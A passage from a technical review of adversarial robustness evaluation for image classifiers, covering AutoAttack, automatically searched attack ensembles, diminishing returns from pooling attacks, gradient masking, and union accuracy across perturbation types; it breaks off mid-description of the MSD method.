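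Halmosi and colleagues tested a model from the same family with ten attacks, four of which came from an earlier version of SEA. When they ranked the attacks on each image by mIoU, the most successful attack was the strongest on 45.8% of the images and the second most successful on 24.9%, so no single attack could replace the set. The model's pixel accuracy under attack was still 71.84%, but its average per-image mIoU fell from 74.07% to 13.20%. The attacks had mostly erased small objects, which contribute few pixels, and had affected larger ones less. The choice of measure therefore affects both which attack is selected and how robust the model appears. Halmosi and colleagues recommend reporting the per-image average alongside the usual scores.

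### Searching for chains of attacks

Croce and Hein chose AutoAttack's parts by hand. Other researchers have tried to let a search algorithm choose the attacks and their settings.

In *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) search for chains of attacks in which each attack starts from the altered image the previous one produced. An early attack can move the image close to the boundary between two classes, where a later attack can succeed more easily. The changes add up along the chain, so a projection step after each attack cuts them back to the permitted limit.

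Their search space contains 32 operations: six attacks for l-infinity limits, six for l2 limits, 19 for changes without a fixed size limit, and one that leaves the image as it is. Each attack in a chain has one of eight strengths and one of eight iteration counts. For l-infinity limits there are seven operations, counting the one that does nothing, so a chain of length three has (8 × 8 × 7)³, or about 90 million, possible settings. A genetic algorithm starts with random chains, then recombines and mutates the better ones. It minimizes

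−(number of images broken) + α · (total iterations)

where α sets the price of an iteration. On CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues searched on 4,000 training images and evaluated the winning chain on the 10,000 test images.

"Composite Adversarial Attacks" reports that its chains of attacks beat ten leading attacks on 11 defenses and ran six times faster than AutoAttack. In a two-attack example, a spatial transformation followed by a one-step gradient attack reached an error rate 26% higher than pooling the two. That comparison favors the chain because chaining applies both kinds of change to the same image, while pooling only chooses between them.

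On strong defenses the gain in accuracy is much smaller. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) later reported results for both methods on 13 defenses. The chains' figures are all within 0.15 percentage points of AutoAttack's, and AutoAttack's are lower on two defenses, so the main advantage of chains on these models is speed.

The order of attacks in a chain matters because each attack changes the next one's starting point. Mao and colleagues still keep the output of every step and count an image as broken if any of these outputs fools the model.

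### Adding the attack with the best return

Liu and colleagues build an ordinary ensemble, whose attacks run separately, with a method they call AutoAE. Their search space consists of pairs of an attack and a number of iterations. They used 11 candidate attacks, five for l-infinity limits and six for l2 limits, with eight possible iteration counts for each. Let Q(E) be the share of training images that ensemble E breaks. Starting from an empty ensemble, AutoAE repeatedly adds the attack a and iteration count t with the highest value of

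[Q(E with a run for t iterations) − Q(E)] / t

AutoAE adds the attack that breaks the most surviving images per extra iteration. If one candidate would break 20 more images in 100 iterations and another would break 8 more in 20, AutoAE adds the second, because it breaks 0.4 images per iteration and the first breaks only 0.2. It stops when no candidate breaks any new images, or when the next addition would take the total above 1,000 iterations. After stopping, if the same attack appears twice, it deletes the shorter run.

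The construction takes little compute, because Liu and colleagues can run every candidate once, store the success table and calculate Q from it for any combination. The greedy rule also guarantees that the ensemble's success rate on the images used for construction is at least 63% of the best rate any ensemble could reach with the same number of iterations.

Liu and colleagues tested whether such an ensemble works on unfamiliar models. They built one for each of two distance measures, using 5,000 training images and a fairly weak adversarially trained network, then ran both unchanged on 45 leading defenses from RobustBench. The measured robust accuracy was at least as low as under AutoAttack and, where available, Composite Adversarial Attacks in 44 cases, and lower than any previously known result in 29.

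In 22 of the 29 cases, AutoAE lowered the best known accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The reductions were larger on ImageNet, between 0.18 and 1.44 points. The largest was for one l2 defense on CIFAR-10, whose accuracy fell from 67.68% to 64.40%. Accuracy changed by at most 0.04 points for each of the other 14 l2 defenses.

Liu and colleagues also report a figure that is harder to believe. They built a new ensemble specifically for the top CIFAR-10 model and report that it reduced accuracy to 46.3%, compared with 66.53% for their general ensemble. Both ensembles draw on the same pool of candidates, and the new one consists of four familiar gradient attacks with 126 to 250 iterations each. A further 20-point drop from choosing different attacks of this kind would need an explanation, and they give none.

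AutoAE can only combine attacks from its pool, and all 11 candidates use gradients. The published ensembles therefore lack a gradient-free attack, such as Square Attack, that could expose a model with masked gradients. An evaluator could add one to the pool, but AutoAE would select it only if the model used for construction had weaknesses that the gradient attacks missed.

### Searching for attacks on a particular defense

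AutoAttack and the general AutoAE ensembles don't change with the defense. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool, Adaptive AutoAttack or A³, that searches for a new sequence of attacks for every model it tests. The tool needs access to the model's implementation.

The tool's search space has three parts, which Yao and colleagues took from attacks that experts had designed by hand. First, the tool can change the network it attacks, either by removing a layer or by replacing the layer with a smoother approximation when it computes gradients. Second, it can choose among eight attack algorithms, including APGD, FAB and Square Attack, and set their parameters. Third, it can choose the loss. An altered input counts as a success only if it fools the original network.

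The search first looks for a change to the network that helps the attack, using APGD as a trial attack. It then builds a sequence of three attacks, choosing each one to break as many as possible of the inputs that survived the earlier ones, with the loss as a tie-breaker. To choose each attack, the search tries 64 candidates on 100 inputs, then the best 16 on 200 inputs, then the best four on 400, and adds the winner to the sequence.

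This schedule limits the number of runs in the search. Testing 64 candidates on 100 inputs takes 6,400 runs, and each later round takes half as many as the one before. Finding one attack therefore takes fewer than 12,800 runs, and finding three takes fewer than 38,400. Running the finished sequence on 10,000 test inputs takes up to 30,000 more. If every run has the same time limit, the search's maximum time is about 1.3 times that of the finished sequence, excluding the quick initial search for changes to the network. With a limit of 3 seconds, which Yao and colleagues used for many of their models, an evaluator who processes one input at a time would spend at most 32 hours searching and 25 hours attacking.

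Yao and colleagues compared A³ with AutoAttack on 24 defenses. On ten of them, A³ produced between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples, and on the others it was about as strong or slightly stronger. The benefit depends on whether the defense has a weakness that a fixed ensemble misses. One model with obfuscated gradients had an accuracy of 19.82% under AutoAttack and 11.11% under A³, while another model had 44.78% and 44.69%. The search selected APGD more often than any other algorithm, usually with a loss other than cross-entropy, but for one defense it selected three versions of Square Attack. Yao and colleagues also kept older, weaker attacks in the pool because a weak attack sometimes evades a detector that catches stronger ones.

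These results partly counter the view of Tramèr and colleagues that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. A³ automates much of the trial and error, but every attack it finds combines parts that people had already invented. In 2021, Yao and colleagues thought that fully automated methods could not invent a truly new attack.

As of 2026, none of the three search methods has replaced AutoAttack as the standard test on RobustBench. The leaderboard also lists lower robust accuracies from other attacks, such as the attack on the *MeanSparse* network. A³ can automatically try replacing a module with a stand-in, as that attack does, but it has only three types of stand-in, and they may not suit every module.

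## How much each further attack adds

Every attack in an ensemble takes computing time, so an evaluator has to decide which attacks are worth adding. Croce and Hein argued that an extra attack can keep the evaluation from overstating robustness when the others fail badly, or break a few inputs that even the best of the others missed. We can measure both benefits from the separate and pooled accuracies they published for AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models. The figures are historical, since the models date from about 2018 to 2020, but they cover many kinds of defense.

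### Insurance against an attack that fails

In 2020, Pang and colleagues proposed a defense that replaces the usual training loss. Their network classifies 93.52% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. APGD on the cross-entropy loss alone leaves its accuracy at 89.48%, which would make it the most robust CIFAR-10 model among the 49. Targeted APGD and FAB each reduce its accuracy to 0.00%.

Tramèr and colleagues found that the same defense tended to give the highest-scoring class a score near 0 and all the others scores near −200. A gap that large makes the cross-entropy gradient round to zero, but it doesn't affect the DLR loss.

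Each of the four attacks fails badly somewhere. The table gives the largest amount by which each one fell behind the best attack on the same model:

| Attack | Largest shortfall | Accuracy left by this attack and by the best one |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 89.5 points | 89.48% and 0.00% |
| Square Attack | 88.5 points | 88.55% and 0.01% |
| Targeted FAB | 58.8 points | 79.28% and 20.44% |
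| Targeted APGD | 11.9 points | 32.34% and 20.44% |

Croce and Hein's text puts Square Attack's largest shortfall at 70 points, but a model in their appendix shows the larger figure.

Targeted APGD is the safest choice for an evaluator who can run only one attack. It was the strongest of the four on 33 models and tied for strongest on two more. On eight of the nine MNIST models, however, Square Attack was the strongest, and targeted APGD alone left accuracy 0.8 to 5.6 points higher than the pool did. Square Attack was the weakest of the four on most of the CIFAR-10 models.

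Most of AutoAttack's improvement over the original evaluations came from this insurance, that is, from including an attack that worked. Combining results input by input added little. AutoAttack's pooled accuracy was lower than the figure in the original paper for 48 of the 49 models, and more than 10 points lower for 13 of them. The strongest single attack on each model would also have given a lower accuracy than the original figure for the same 48.

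Single-attack evaluations can still mislead. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% accuracy for one CIFAR-10 model under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. The paper attributes the lower figure to AutoAttack's mix of complementary attacks. Croce and Hein's results suggest a simpler explanation, that one of AutoAttack's four attacks is much stronger than plain PGD on this model. The paper gives only AutoAttack's combined result, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

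### Why evaluators cannot pick the best attack in advance

An evaluator could rely on a single attack if the same one were strongest in every setting. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*. They split known attacks into interchangeable components, such as the loss, the optimizer, the distance measure and the use of a random starting point, and recombined them in every possible way. This gave 576 attacks, 568 of which nobody had tried before. They ran all 576 on seven datasets, including images, malware and network traffic, against models with and without adversarial training.

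They defined a "Pareto Ensemble Attack" as a yardstick. For each budget, which limits the size of the change and in some tests also the computing time, it takes the result of whichever attack leaves the lowest accuracy. It doesn't combine the attacks' results input by input, so it can miss inputs that only a weaker attack breaks.

None of the 576 attacks was best at every budget. Sheatsley and colleagues ranked the attacks by how closely each followed the yardstick, and compared the rankings between settings. Rankings for one distance measure poorly predicted rankings for another, and rankings for CIFAR-10 barely agreed with those for any other dataset. Adversarial training could also overturn a ranking. For l2 limits on MNIST, the ten best attacks against the ordinary model had a median rank of 445 against the adversarially trained one.

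Random starting points worked poorly under a limit on the number of changed values, because the random start uses up most of the limit before the search begins. A technique from an older attack rewrites the image in terms of another variable so that its values always stay in the valid range. It did worse than the alternative in all 86 statistically significant comparisons involving it.

Sheatsley and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, and against adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, cross-entropy beat the DLR loss in 96% of paired comparisons. Croce and Hein's targeted APGD uses the DLR loss and beat the cross-entropy version on every CIFAR-10 model they tested. Without targets, however, DLR lost to cross-entropy on some of the same models. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, untargeted DLR left 46.03% accuracy, compared with 44.75% for cross-entropy. At least part of targeted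 APGD's advantage therefore comes from trying nine target classes rather than from the loss.

A ranking can also hide attacks that would be useful in an ensemble. On MNIST, FAB and the older attack DeepFool cut accuracy steeply with very small changes to the inputs, but neither brought it below 1%. Sheatsley and colleagues ranked the l2 attacks by the budget needed to get accuracy below 1%, so these two came 136th and 137th. In an ensemble, other attacks could have broken the few inputs they left.

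### The gain over the best single attack

The other benefit, the difference between best-single-attack accuracy and pooled accuracy, is usually tiny. Across Croce and Hein's 49 models, the median gain is 0.02 percentage points, or two images in 10,000, and eleven models have no gain at all. The gain exceeds one point for only five models, which account for about two thirds of the total gain.

The next table lists ten of the CIFAR-10 models, with a limit of 8/255 or 0.031. All except the k-Winners-Take-All network are named after the researchers who proposed them. The first four numeric columns show accuracy under each attack.

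| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square | Pooled | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon et al. | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 0.01 |
| Mądry et al. | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 0.24 |
| Ding et al. | 50.12 | 41.74 | 42.47 | 55.53 | 41.44 | 0.30 |
| Atzmon et al. | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 0.51 |
| Zhang and Wang | 64.42 | 37.29 | 38.48 | 59.12 | 36.64 | 0.65 |
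| Zhang and Xu | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 | 1.09 |
| Kim and Wang | 56.64 | 35.93 | 35.41 | 61.30 | 34.22 | 1.19 |
| Wang and Zhang, model 1 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 | 1.84 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 1.94 |
| Wang and Zhang, model 2 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 2.17 |

Most of the models with large gains show signs of gradient masking. Excluding MNIST, Square Attack beats cross-entropy APGD on seven of 40 models, which is a warning sign of masking. The median gain is 0.65 points on those seven models and 0.02 points on the other 33. The mean gains are 0.91 and 0.18 points, respectively.

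This sample shows a link, but a loose one. Two of the seven are networks from Pang and colleagues' 2020 paper, with gains of 0.00 and 0.02 points. Their unusual scores make the cross-entropy loss ineffective, but targeted APGD still works and leaves almost nothing for the other attacks to add. The sign is also absent for the Kim and Wang model and the first Wang and Zhang model, whose gains are among the largest. On MNIST, Square Attack beats cross-entropy APGD on all nine models, yet no gain exceeds 0.16 points, because Square Attack alone breaks nearly every input that the pool breaks.

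Masking therefore produces a large gain only when no single attack overcomes it and the attacks fail on different inputs. The ten models in the table are also weaker evidence for this pattern than ten independent models would be, because four of them come from papers that share an author and may have the same weakness.

Very small gains may not reflect a real difference between the attacks. Some attacks are randomized, so running the same attack again can also break another image or two.

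### What independent attacks would have achieved

If the four attacks succeeded or failed independently of each other, pooling them would have a far larger effect. The network of Mądry and colleagues classifies 87.14% of the clean images correctly. Of those images, 51.4% survive cross-entropy APGD, 50.8% survive targeted APGD, 51.4% survive FAB and 60.9% survive Square Attack. For independent attacks, the shares multiply:

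87.14% × 0.514 × 0.508 × 0.514 × 0.609 ≈ 7.1%

The true pooled accuracy is 44.04%. In a test set of 10,000 images, targeted APGD breaks 4,286 that the model had classified correctly, and the other three attacks together add only 24. Square Attack breaks 3,404 images by itself, so targeted APGD also breaks at least 3,380 of them, or more than 99%, even though Square Attack never uses a gradient. Targeted APGD, the strongest attack, therefore breaks nearly every image that any of the others breaks.

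On the models with larger gains, the attacks are somewhat further from nesting, but they still mostly break the same images, even with masked gradients. If the attacks succeeded independently, accuracy would be 5.0% for the second Wang and Zhang model and 4.2% for the k-Winners-Take-All network. Pooling the attacks moves accuracy about 9% and 12% of the way from the best single attack's result to those values, compared with less than 1% for the network of Mądry and colleagues.

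This is probably because some images are much easier to break than others. Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly. Fifty have no adversarial example within the limit, and each attack independently has a 95% chance of breaking any of the other 50. One attack leaves 52.5 images unbroken on average. Multiplying the overall survival rates for four such attacks would give only 7.6 surviving images. But about 50 survive, because the attacks can't break the 50 safe images and the chance that all four miss a given vulnerable image is 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. The attacks break nearly the same images even though their failures on vulnerable images are independent.

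For a real model, images differ in how large a change is needed to fool it. Any competent attack will break an image that needs only a quarter of the permitted change. Attacks are likely to differ in their results mainly on images that need almost the full amount, and few images may fall in that range. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a similar pattern within a single attack, where vulnerable images often break in the first few steps and extra steps do little against robust ones.

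Masked gradients can weaken the nesting because an attack's success then depends on more than how large a change the image needs. A gradient attack may fail on an image that needs only a small change if the gradients around it are misleading, while a random search breaks the same image.

### What diminishing returns mean exactly

Let Bⱼ be the set of inputs that attack j breaks, out of n inputs. For a set S of attacks, the union coverage is

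U(S) = |⋃ⱼ∈S Bⱼ| / n

Adding an attack a to S raises the coverage by the share of inputs that a breaks and every attack in S misses. Now let T be a larger set that contains all of S. Any input that T misses, S also misses. The attack a therefore finds at most as many new inputs when added to T as when added to S:

U(T ∪ {a}) − U(T) ≤ U(S ∪ {a}) − U(S)

The number of inputs broken by at least one attack is submodular, which means that including more attacks first never increases the number of new broken inputs a further attack adds. This follows from counting alone, so it holds for any model and any attacks, as long as each attack's set of broken inputs stays fixed.

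The inequality compares the gains from adding the same attack to two different sets, so it doesn't imply that the fifth attack in a sequence adds less than the fourth. If an evaluator runs a weak attack first and a strong one next, the second adds more than the first.

The gains never rise if the evaluator uses greedy order, adding the attack with the largest gain at each step. Suppose the evaluator adds attack a and then attack b. By the inequality, b's gain after a is at most the gain b would have had before a. That earlier gain is at most a's gain, because the evaluator chose a over b.

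Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, added attacks in a fixed order rather than greedily. They started with their new Probability Margin Attack (PMA), which raises the difference between the probability of the most likely wrong class and that of the correct class, and then added 16 other attacks. On one CIFAR-10 network, the first four additions lowered accuracy by 0.02, 0.00, 0.05 and 0.01 points. The next nine did not lower it, but the one after that, targeted APGD with the DLR loss, lowered it by another 0.04 points.

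### How close greedy selection comes to the best set

Greedy selection doesn't always find the best small ensemble. Suppose an evaluator has time for two of these three attacks:

| Attack | Inputs broken |
|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 |
| C | 4, 5, 6 |

The greedy evaluator takes A first because it breaks four inputs. Adding B or C then breaks one more, for a total of five. B and C together would have broken all six, so greedy selection reaches 5/6, or 83%, of the best possible coverage.

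Submodularity limits how bad this can get. Let U* be the coverage of the best set of k attacks, and Uₜ the coverage after t greedy choices. Adding all k attacks from the best set at this point would raise the coverage to at least U*. By submodularity, their separate gains must add up to at least U* − Uₜ, so one of them gains at least (U* − Uₜ)/k. The greedy choice gains at least as much, and the remaining shortfall satisfies

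U* − Uₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − 1/k)(U* − Uₜ)

The shortfall starts at U*, so after k choices it is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ U*. Greedy selection therefore reaches at least 75% of the best coverage with two attacks and 68% with four. As k grows, the guarantee falls toward 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The 63% figure for AutoAE comes from this limit, although its rule also accounts for how much computation each attack needs.

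The guarantee for greedy selection is relative to the best set of attacks from the same collection, on the same inputs. If no attack in the collection breaks an input, the best set doesn't break it either. Greedy selection can therefore match the best set's coverage and still leave inputs unbroken on a model whose true robust accuracy is zero.

### When a flat curve misleads

Pooled accuracy often levels off as an evaluator adds attacks. This shows only that the latest attacks broke no new inputs. The remaining inputs may still be unsafe, because similar attacks tend to fail on the same inputs.

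The nine attacks that broke no new images in Xie and colleagues' sequence were all untargeted versions of PGD and APGD with different losses or update rules. The targeted attack that broke four more images tries several wrong classes in turn. An evaluator who stopped after three or four attacks had broken nothing new would have missed those images.

An attack's strength when run alone is a poor guide to how much it will add, as results on another of their ten CIFAR-10 models show. PMA alone reduces this model's accuracy to 68.43%. The Margin Decomposition attack alone reduces accuracy to 68.59%, and adding it to PMA lowers accuracy by a further 0.17 points. PGD with the DLR loss is weaker alone, reducing accuracy to 69.55%, but adding it to PMA lowers accuracy by a further 0.39 points. PMA uses the same two-stage procedure as Margin Decomposition and differs only in its loss, so the two probably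 fail in similar ways.

The k-Winners-Take-All network is a more serious example. An evaluator who ran the two APGD attacks and then FAB would see no improvement from FAB and might stop before running Square Attack. Square Attack left 20.44%, but with twice as many queries and ten restarts it left only 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

Tramèr and colleagues went further on a different network with the same defense, for which its authors had claimed 50.0% accuracy. They plotted the loss near clean images and saw small plateaus separated by sudden jumps. To find the overall slope, they averaged gradients over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image. After 100 steps of this attack, accuracy was 0.16%.

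### A pool of similar attacks and a better one

Tramèr and colleagues also broke a defense that Pang and colleagues had proposed in 2019 and tested with a long list of attacks. It combines several networks and trains them to disagree about the wrong classes, so that a change that fools one is less likely to fool the others. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel value allowed to change by at most 0.01, the strongest version had a reported accuracy of 48.4%.

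The list included PGD and two close variants, BIM and MIM. BIM differs from PGD only in starting from the original image instead of a random point. All three ran for 10 iterations with a step of one tenth of the limit, so an attack that starts from the original image reaches the limit only if every step goes in the same direction. The three attacks therefore shared a fault that pooling them couldn't correct.

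Some of the published results should have raised suspicion. BIM did better than PGD, although a random start normally helps. At a limit of 0.02, the defense also appeared more robust than a leading adversarially trained model, at 30.4% against 27.8%. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the attacks had stopped too early, and improved them one change at a time:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
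| Original evaluation | 48.4% |
| PGD with steps three times as large | 26% |
| The same with 50 iterations | 20% |
| The same with 250 iterations | 10% |
| Three runs on each image | 7% |
| Brendel & Bethge attack added | 5% |
| Brendel & Bethge attack repeated on the survivors | 0% |

The Brendel & Bethge attack starts from a heavily altered image that the model already gets wrong and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers toward the original. It could break the images on which PGD had stalled.

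Most of the drop, about 38 points, came from running PGD with suitable settings. Repeated runs and a different kind of attack removed the last 10 points. Tramèr and colleagues advise evaluators to check that each attack has converged and to add attacks with substantially different strategies instead of more variants of PGD.

This case shows a problem with a badly built pool more than with pooling itself. Croce and Hein tested the same defense at the limit of 0.02, where AutoAttack reduced the reported robust accuracy of 30.4% to 0.00% without any tuning. Square Attack alone left 88.55% on that model, its worst result among the 49, but the gradient attacks broke the inputs it missed. The k-Winners-Take-All network is a harder case for standard pools, because AutoAttack still left 18.50% and the averaged-gradient attack that broke the defense came from studying how it works.

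### How far newer attacks lower AutoAttack's figures

According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is still RobustBench's standard tool, but newer general-purpose attacks have improved on it, mostly by very small amounts.

Xie and colleagues tested 29 of the highest-ranked models on RobustBench, across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. PMA alone gives accuracy within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's on all ten CIFAR-10 models, in about 3% of the time. Adding a targeted APGD attack gives lower accuracy than AutoAttack on all 29 models, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, in about a quarter of the time. On these models, one good attack can therefore break most of the inputs that an ensemble breaks, and a well-chosen second attack can break the rest.

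Their full set of 17 attacks lowered accuracy below AutoAttack's figure by 0.07 to 0.18 points on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 models. On the tenth, accuracy fell by 0.99 points, from 68.06% to 67.07%. Cross-entropy PGD also trails PGD on PMA's loss by the most on this model, by 5.5 points compared with 1.3 to 2.3 on the others. In Croce and Hein's results too, the largest gains from pooling attacks tended to come from models on which cross-entropy attacks failed.

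AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples on datasets with many classes, because its targeted attacks try only the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) points out that a class with a slightly lower score may be easier to reach if its score rises faster as the image changes. For each of the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes, MALT divides the gap between its score and the correct class's score by the size of that gap's gradient. It then runs targeted APGD on the nine classes with the smallest ratios.

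Melamed and colleagues show two ImageNet images that AutoAttack failed to break. MALT broke them by targeting the classes ranked 18th and 52nd by score. Both of AutoAttack's targeted attacks would have skipped those classes, so the second one didn't help.

Across four CIFAR-100 models and five ImageNet models, accuracy under MALT was between 0 and 0.07 percentage points lower than under AutoAttack. MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke, so adding AutoAttack would not have lowered accuracy further on these models. MALT also ran about five times faster on ImageNet. These models were adversarially trained and near the top of RobustBench, so the result doesn't justify leaving out Square Attack when testing a new defense that might mask its gradients.

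Shortening AutoAttack to save time can add more error to the measurement than these newer attacks remove. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* left out FAB and cut the number of steps from 100 to 40, and its reported accuracies were about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench. The shorter runs are the more likely cause, since FAB adds almost nothing to a full targeted APGD run on most robust models. The paper argues that comparisons remain fair because it used the same shortened test on every model. That is true only if the test misses about the same share of images on each model, and Croce and Hein's results show that an attack's failure rate can vary considerably between defenses.

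The small improvements from newer attacks don't prove that AutoAttack's figures are accurate for every defense. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that masked gradients are unlikely to have inflated its results, because AutoAttack combines varied attacks, including one that needs no gradients. This argument is reasonable for ordinary adversarially trained models, on which many different attacks agree to within a fraction of a point, but weaker for a defense that adds a new component. An attack designed for *MeanSparse* lowered its accuracy by a further 3.1 points after AutoAttack, about twenty times the largest gain from PMA with targeted APGD on any of the 29 models.

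## Combining attacks that use different kinds of perturbation

AutoAttack's four attacks all stay within the same limit on one distance measure. Evaluators can also pool attacks from several threat models, such as l1, l2 and l-infinity limits, rotations and color changes. An input then counts as robust only if none of these attacks succeeds. Papers usually call the result union accuracy, which is ordinary pooled accuracy over a wider set of attacks.

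### What the wider pool measures

Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the sets of changes that the separate threat models permit. The pooled figure estimates accuracy against an attacker who can use any change in S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ and can choose a different type of change for each input. Most defenses are claimed to withstand only weaker attackers.

The usual limits on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 for l-infinity, 0.5 for l2 and 12 for l1, the sum of the absolute changes to all values. An l1 attacker can change 12 of an image's 3,072 values across their full range, or every value by about 1/255. An l-infinity attacker who changes every value by 8/255 makes a total change of about 96, eight times the l1 limit. None of the three regions contains another, so an input that survives one type of attack is not guaranteed to survive another.

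The evaluator checks each attack against its own limit, so pooling doesn't mix units as DEEPSEC's average over threat models did. But the relative size of the limits determines which type of perturbation affects the pooled result most. In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) trained and tested networks under two unusual sets of limits. With l-infinity at only 2/255, one network kept 73.3% accuracy under l-infinity attacks, 64.9% under l2 and 59.1% under l1. Its pooled accuracy was also 59.1%, so the l1 attacks determined the result. With l-infinity at 8/255 and l2 raised to 1.5, another network kept 43.4% under l-infinity, 37.2% under l2 and 51.1% under l1. Its pooled accuracy was 37.1%, almost the same as under the l2 attacks alone. A pooled figure is therefore hard to interpret without the limit for every type.

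### When such a pool is fair

A pool of attacks is a fair test of a defense's claim if the claim covers every perturbation type in the pool, at the limits used. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, note that defenses are generally not meant to resist attacks outside their threat model.

Testing outside that scope is still useful to someone who wants to deploy the model. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models under several distance measures. Their average accuracy across the measures was 12.3 points lower than under l-infinity alone, and their worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points lower. *Auto-ART* concludes that testing with l-infinity alone overestimates robustness. That is true of robustness in general, but the l-infinity figures may still be accurate for robustness to l-infinity perturbations. A good result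 under one measure also doesn't predict good results under the others. Scionis and colleagues rank CIFAR-10 models separately under four distance measures, and a different model comes first in each ranking.

Every type of perturbation in the pool must also leave the correct label unchanged. A small rotation does, but a handwritten 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9, and counting that as a successful attack would make the model look less robust than it is.

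### Why resisting one type can cost robustness to another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, asked whether one model can resist several types at once. They define two error rates. Let R(S) be the error rate when the attacker can use any change in S. Then

R_avg = (1/n) Σᵢ R(Sᵢ)

R_max = R(S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ)

R_max is one minus the true accuracy that pooling estimates, and it is never lower than R_avg. They consider R_max the more natural measure for security.

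"Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations" proves a trade-off between robustness to l-infinity and l1 perturbations for an artificial task with two equally likely labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature, x₀, which equals y with probability p₀ ≥ 0.5 and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for a positive constant α. R_avg is the adversarial error rate averaged over the two perturbation types. If the l-infinity limit is 2η and the l1 limit is 2, R_avg is at least 50% for every classifier, so none does better than always answering +1.

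The l1 attacker takes an input from class +1 and flips the sign of x₀, an l1 change of exactly 2. The l-infinity attacker takes an input from class −1 and raises every weak feature by 2η, so that their mean becomes +η. Both altered inputs follow the same distribution, with x₀ equal to −1 with probability p₀ and weak features centered on +η, so the classifier can't distinguish them. Answering −1 is wrong for the l1 attacker's input and answering +1 is wrong for the l-infinity attacker's, so the two error rates add up to at least 100%. The same holds with the classes swapped.

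Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for l-infinity perturbations and rotation-translations. They arrange the features in a grid and draw x₀ from a normal distribution centered on y. A rotation or translation can hide x₀ among the weak features by moving it to one of N positions. R_avg is then at least 1/2 − O(1/√N), a bound that approaches 1/2 as N grows.

These proofs don't show that real images force the same trade-off, and Tramèr and Boneh stress that their data are much simpler. Even in this task, the conflict depends on the perturbation limits, since under other limits a nonlinear classifier can resist both l1 and l-infinity changes.

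Experiments on real images find that robustness to one type of attack can conflict with robustness to another, though not always in both directions. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) fine-tuned a model against one type of attack at a time and measured the effect on the others. Training on l1, l2 or l-infinity attacks improved robustness to most "semantic" attacks, which include natural corruptions, but training on most semantic attacks reduced robustness to l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks.

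### Training against several types at once

Tramèr and Boneh propose two kinds of adversarial training, each aimed at one of their error rates. Both generate one altered image of each type for every training image. "Avg" training uses all of them and minimizes the average loss, while "max" training uses only the one with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, with limits of 4/255 for l-infinity and 2000/255 (about 7.8) for l1, Tramèr and Boneh measured these accuracies on 1,000 test images:

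| Training | l-infinity | l1 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| l1 only | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Avg | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Max | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

If a single network could match both specialists, its pooled accuracy could reach 66.2%. Max training falls 5.1 points short, mostly because the network is less robust to each type of perturbation than the corresponding specialist. Its pooled accuracy is only 1.4 points below its accuracy under l1 attacks alone. The two types mostly break the same images, as attacks within one threat model do. The max-trained network classifies 91.2% of clean images correctly, so if the two types succeeded independently, its pooled accuracy would be about 45%.

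On MNIST, networks trained against a single perturbation type kept 91.1% accuracy under l-infinity, 78.5% under l1 and 71.8% under l2, but the best network trained on all three had a pooled accuracy of only 52.4%. Gradient masking was part of the reason. The network had learned to resist l-infinity changes by ignoring pixel values below a threshold. An l1 or l2 attacker can push a few pixels past that threshold, but the gradient is zero until they cross it, so gradient attacks failed where gradient-free ones succeeded. A pool of attacks covering several perturbation types needs a gradient-free attack for each type, because a strong l-infinity result doesn't rule out masking under l1 or l2.

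Maini and colleagues objected that max training searches each region separately. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), builds a single altered image and reconsiders the type at every step. From the current change δ, it computes one candidate for each distance measure p:

δₚ = Πₚ( δ + vₚ(δ) )

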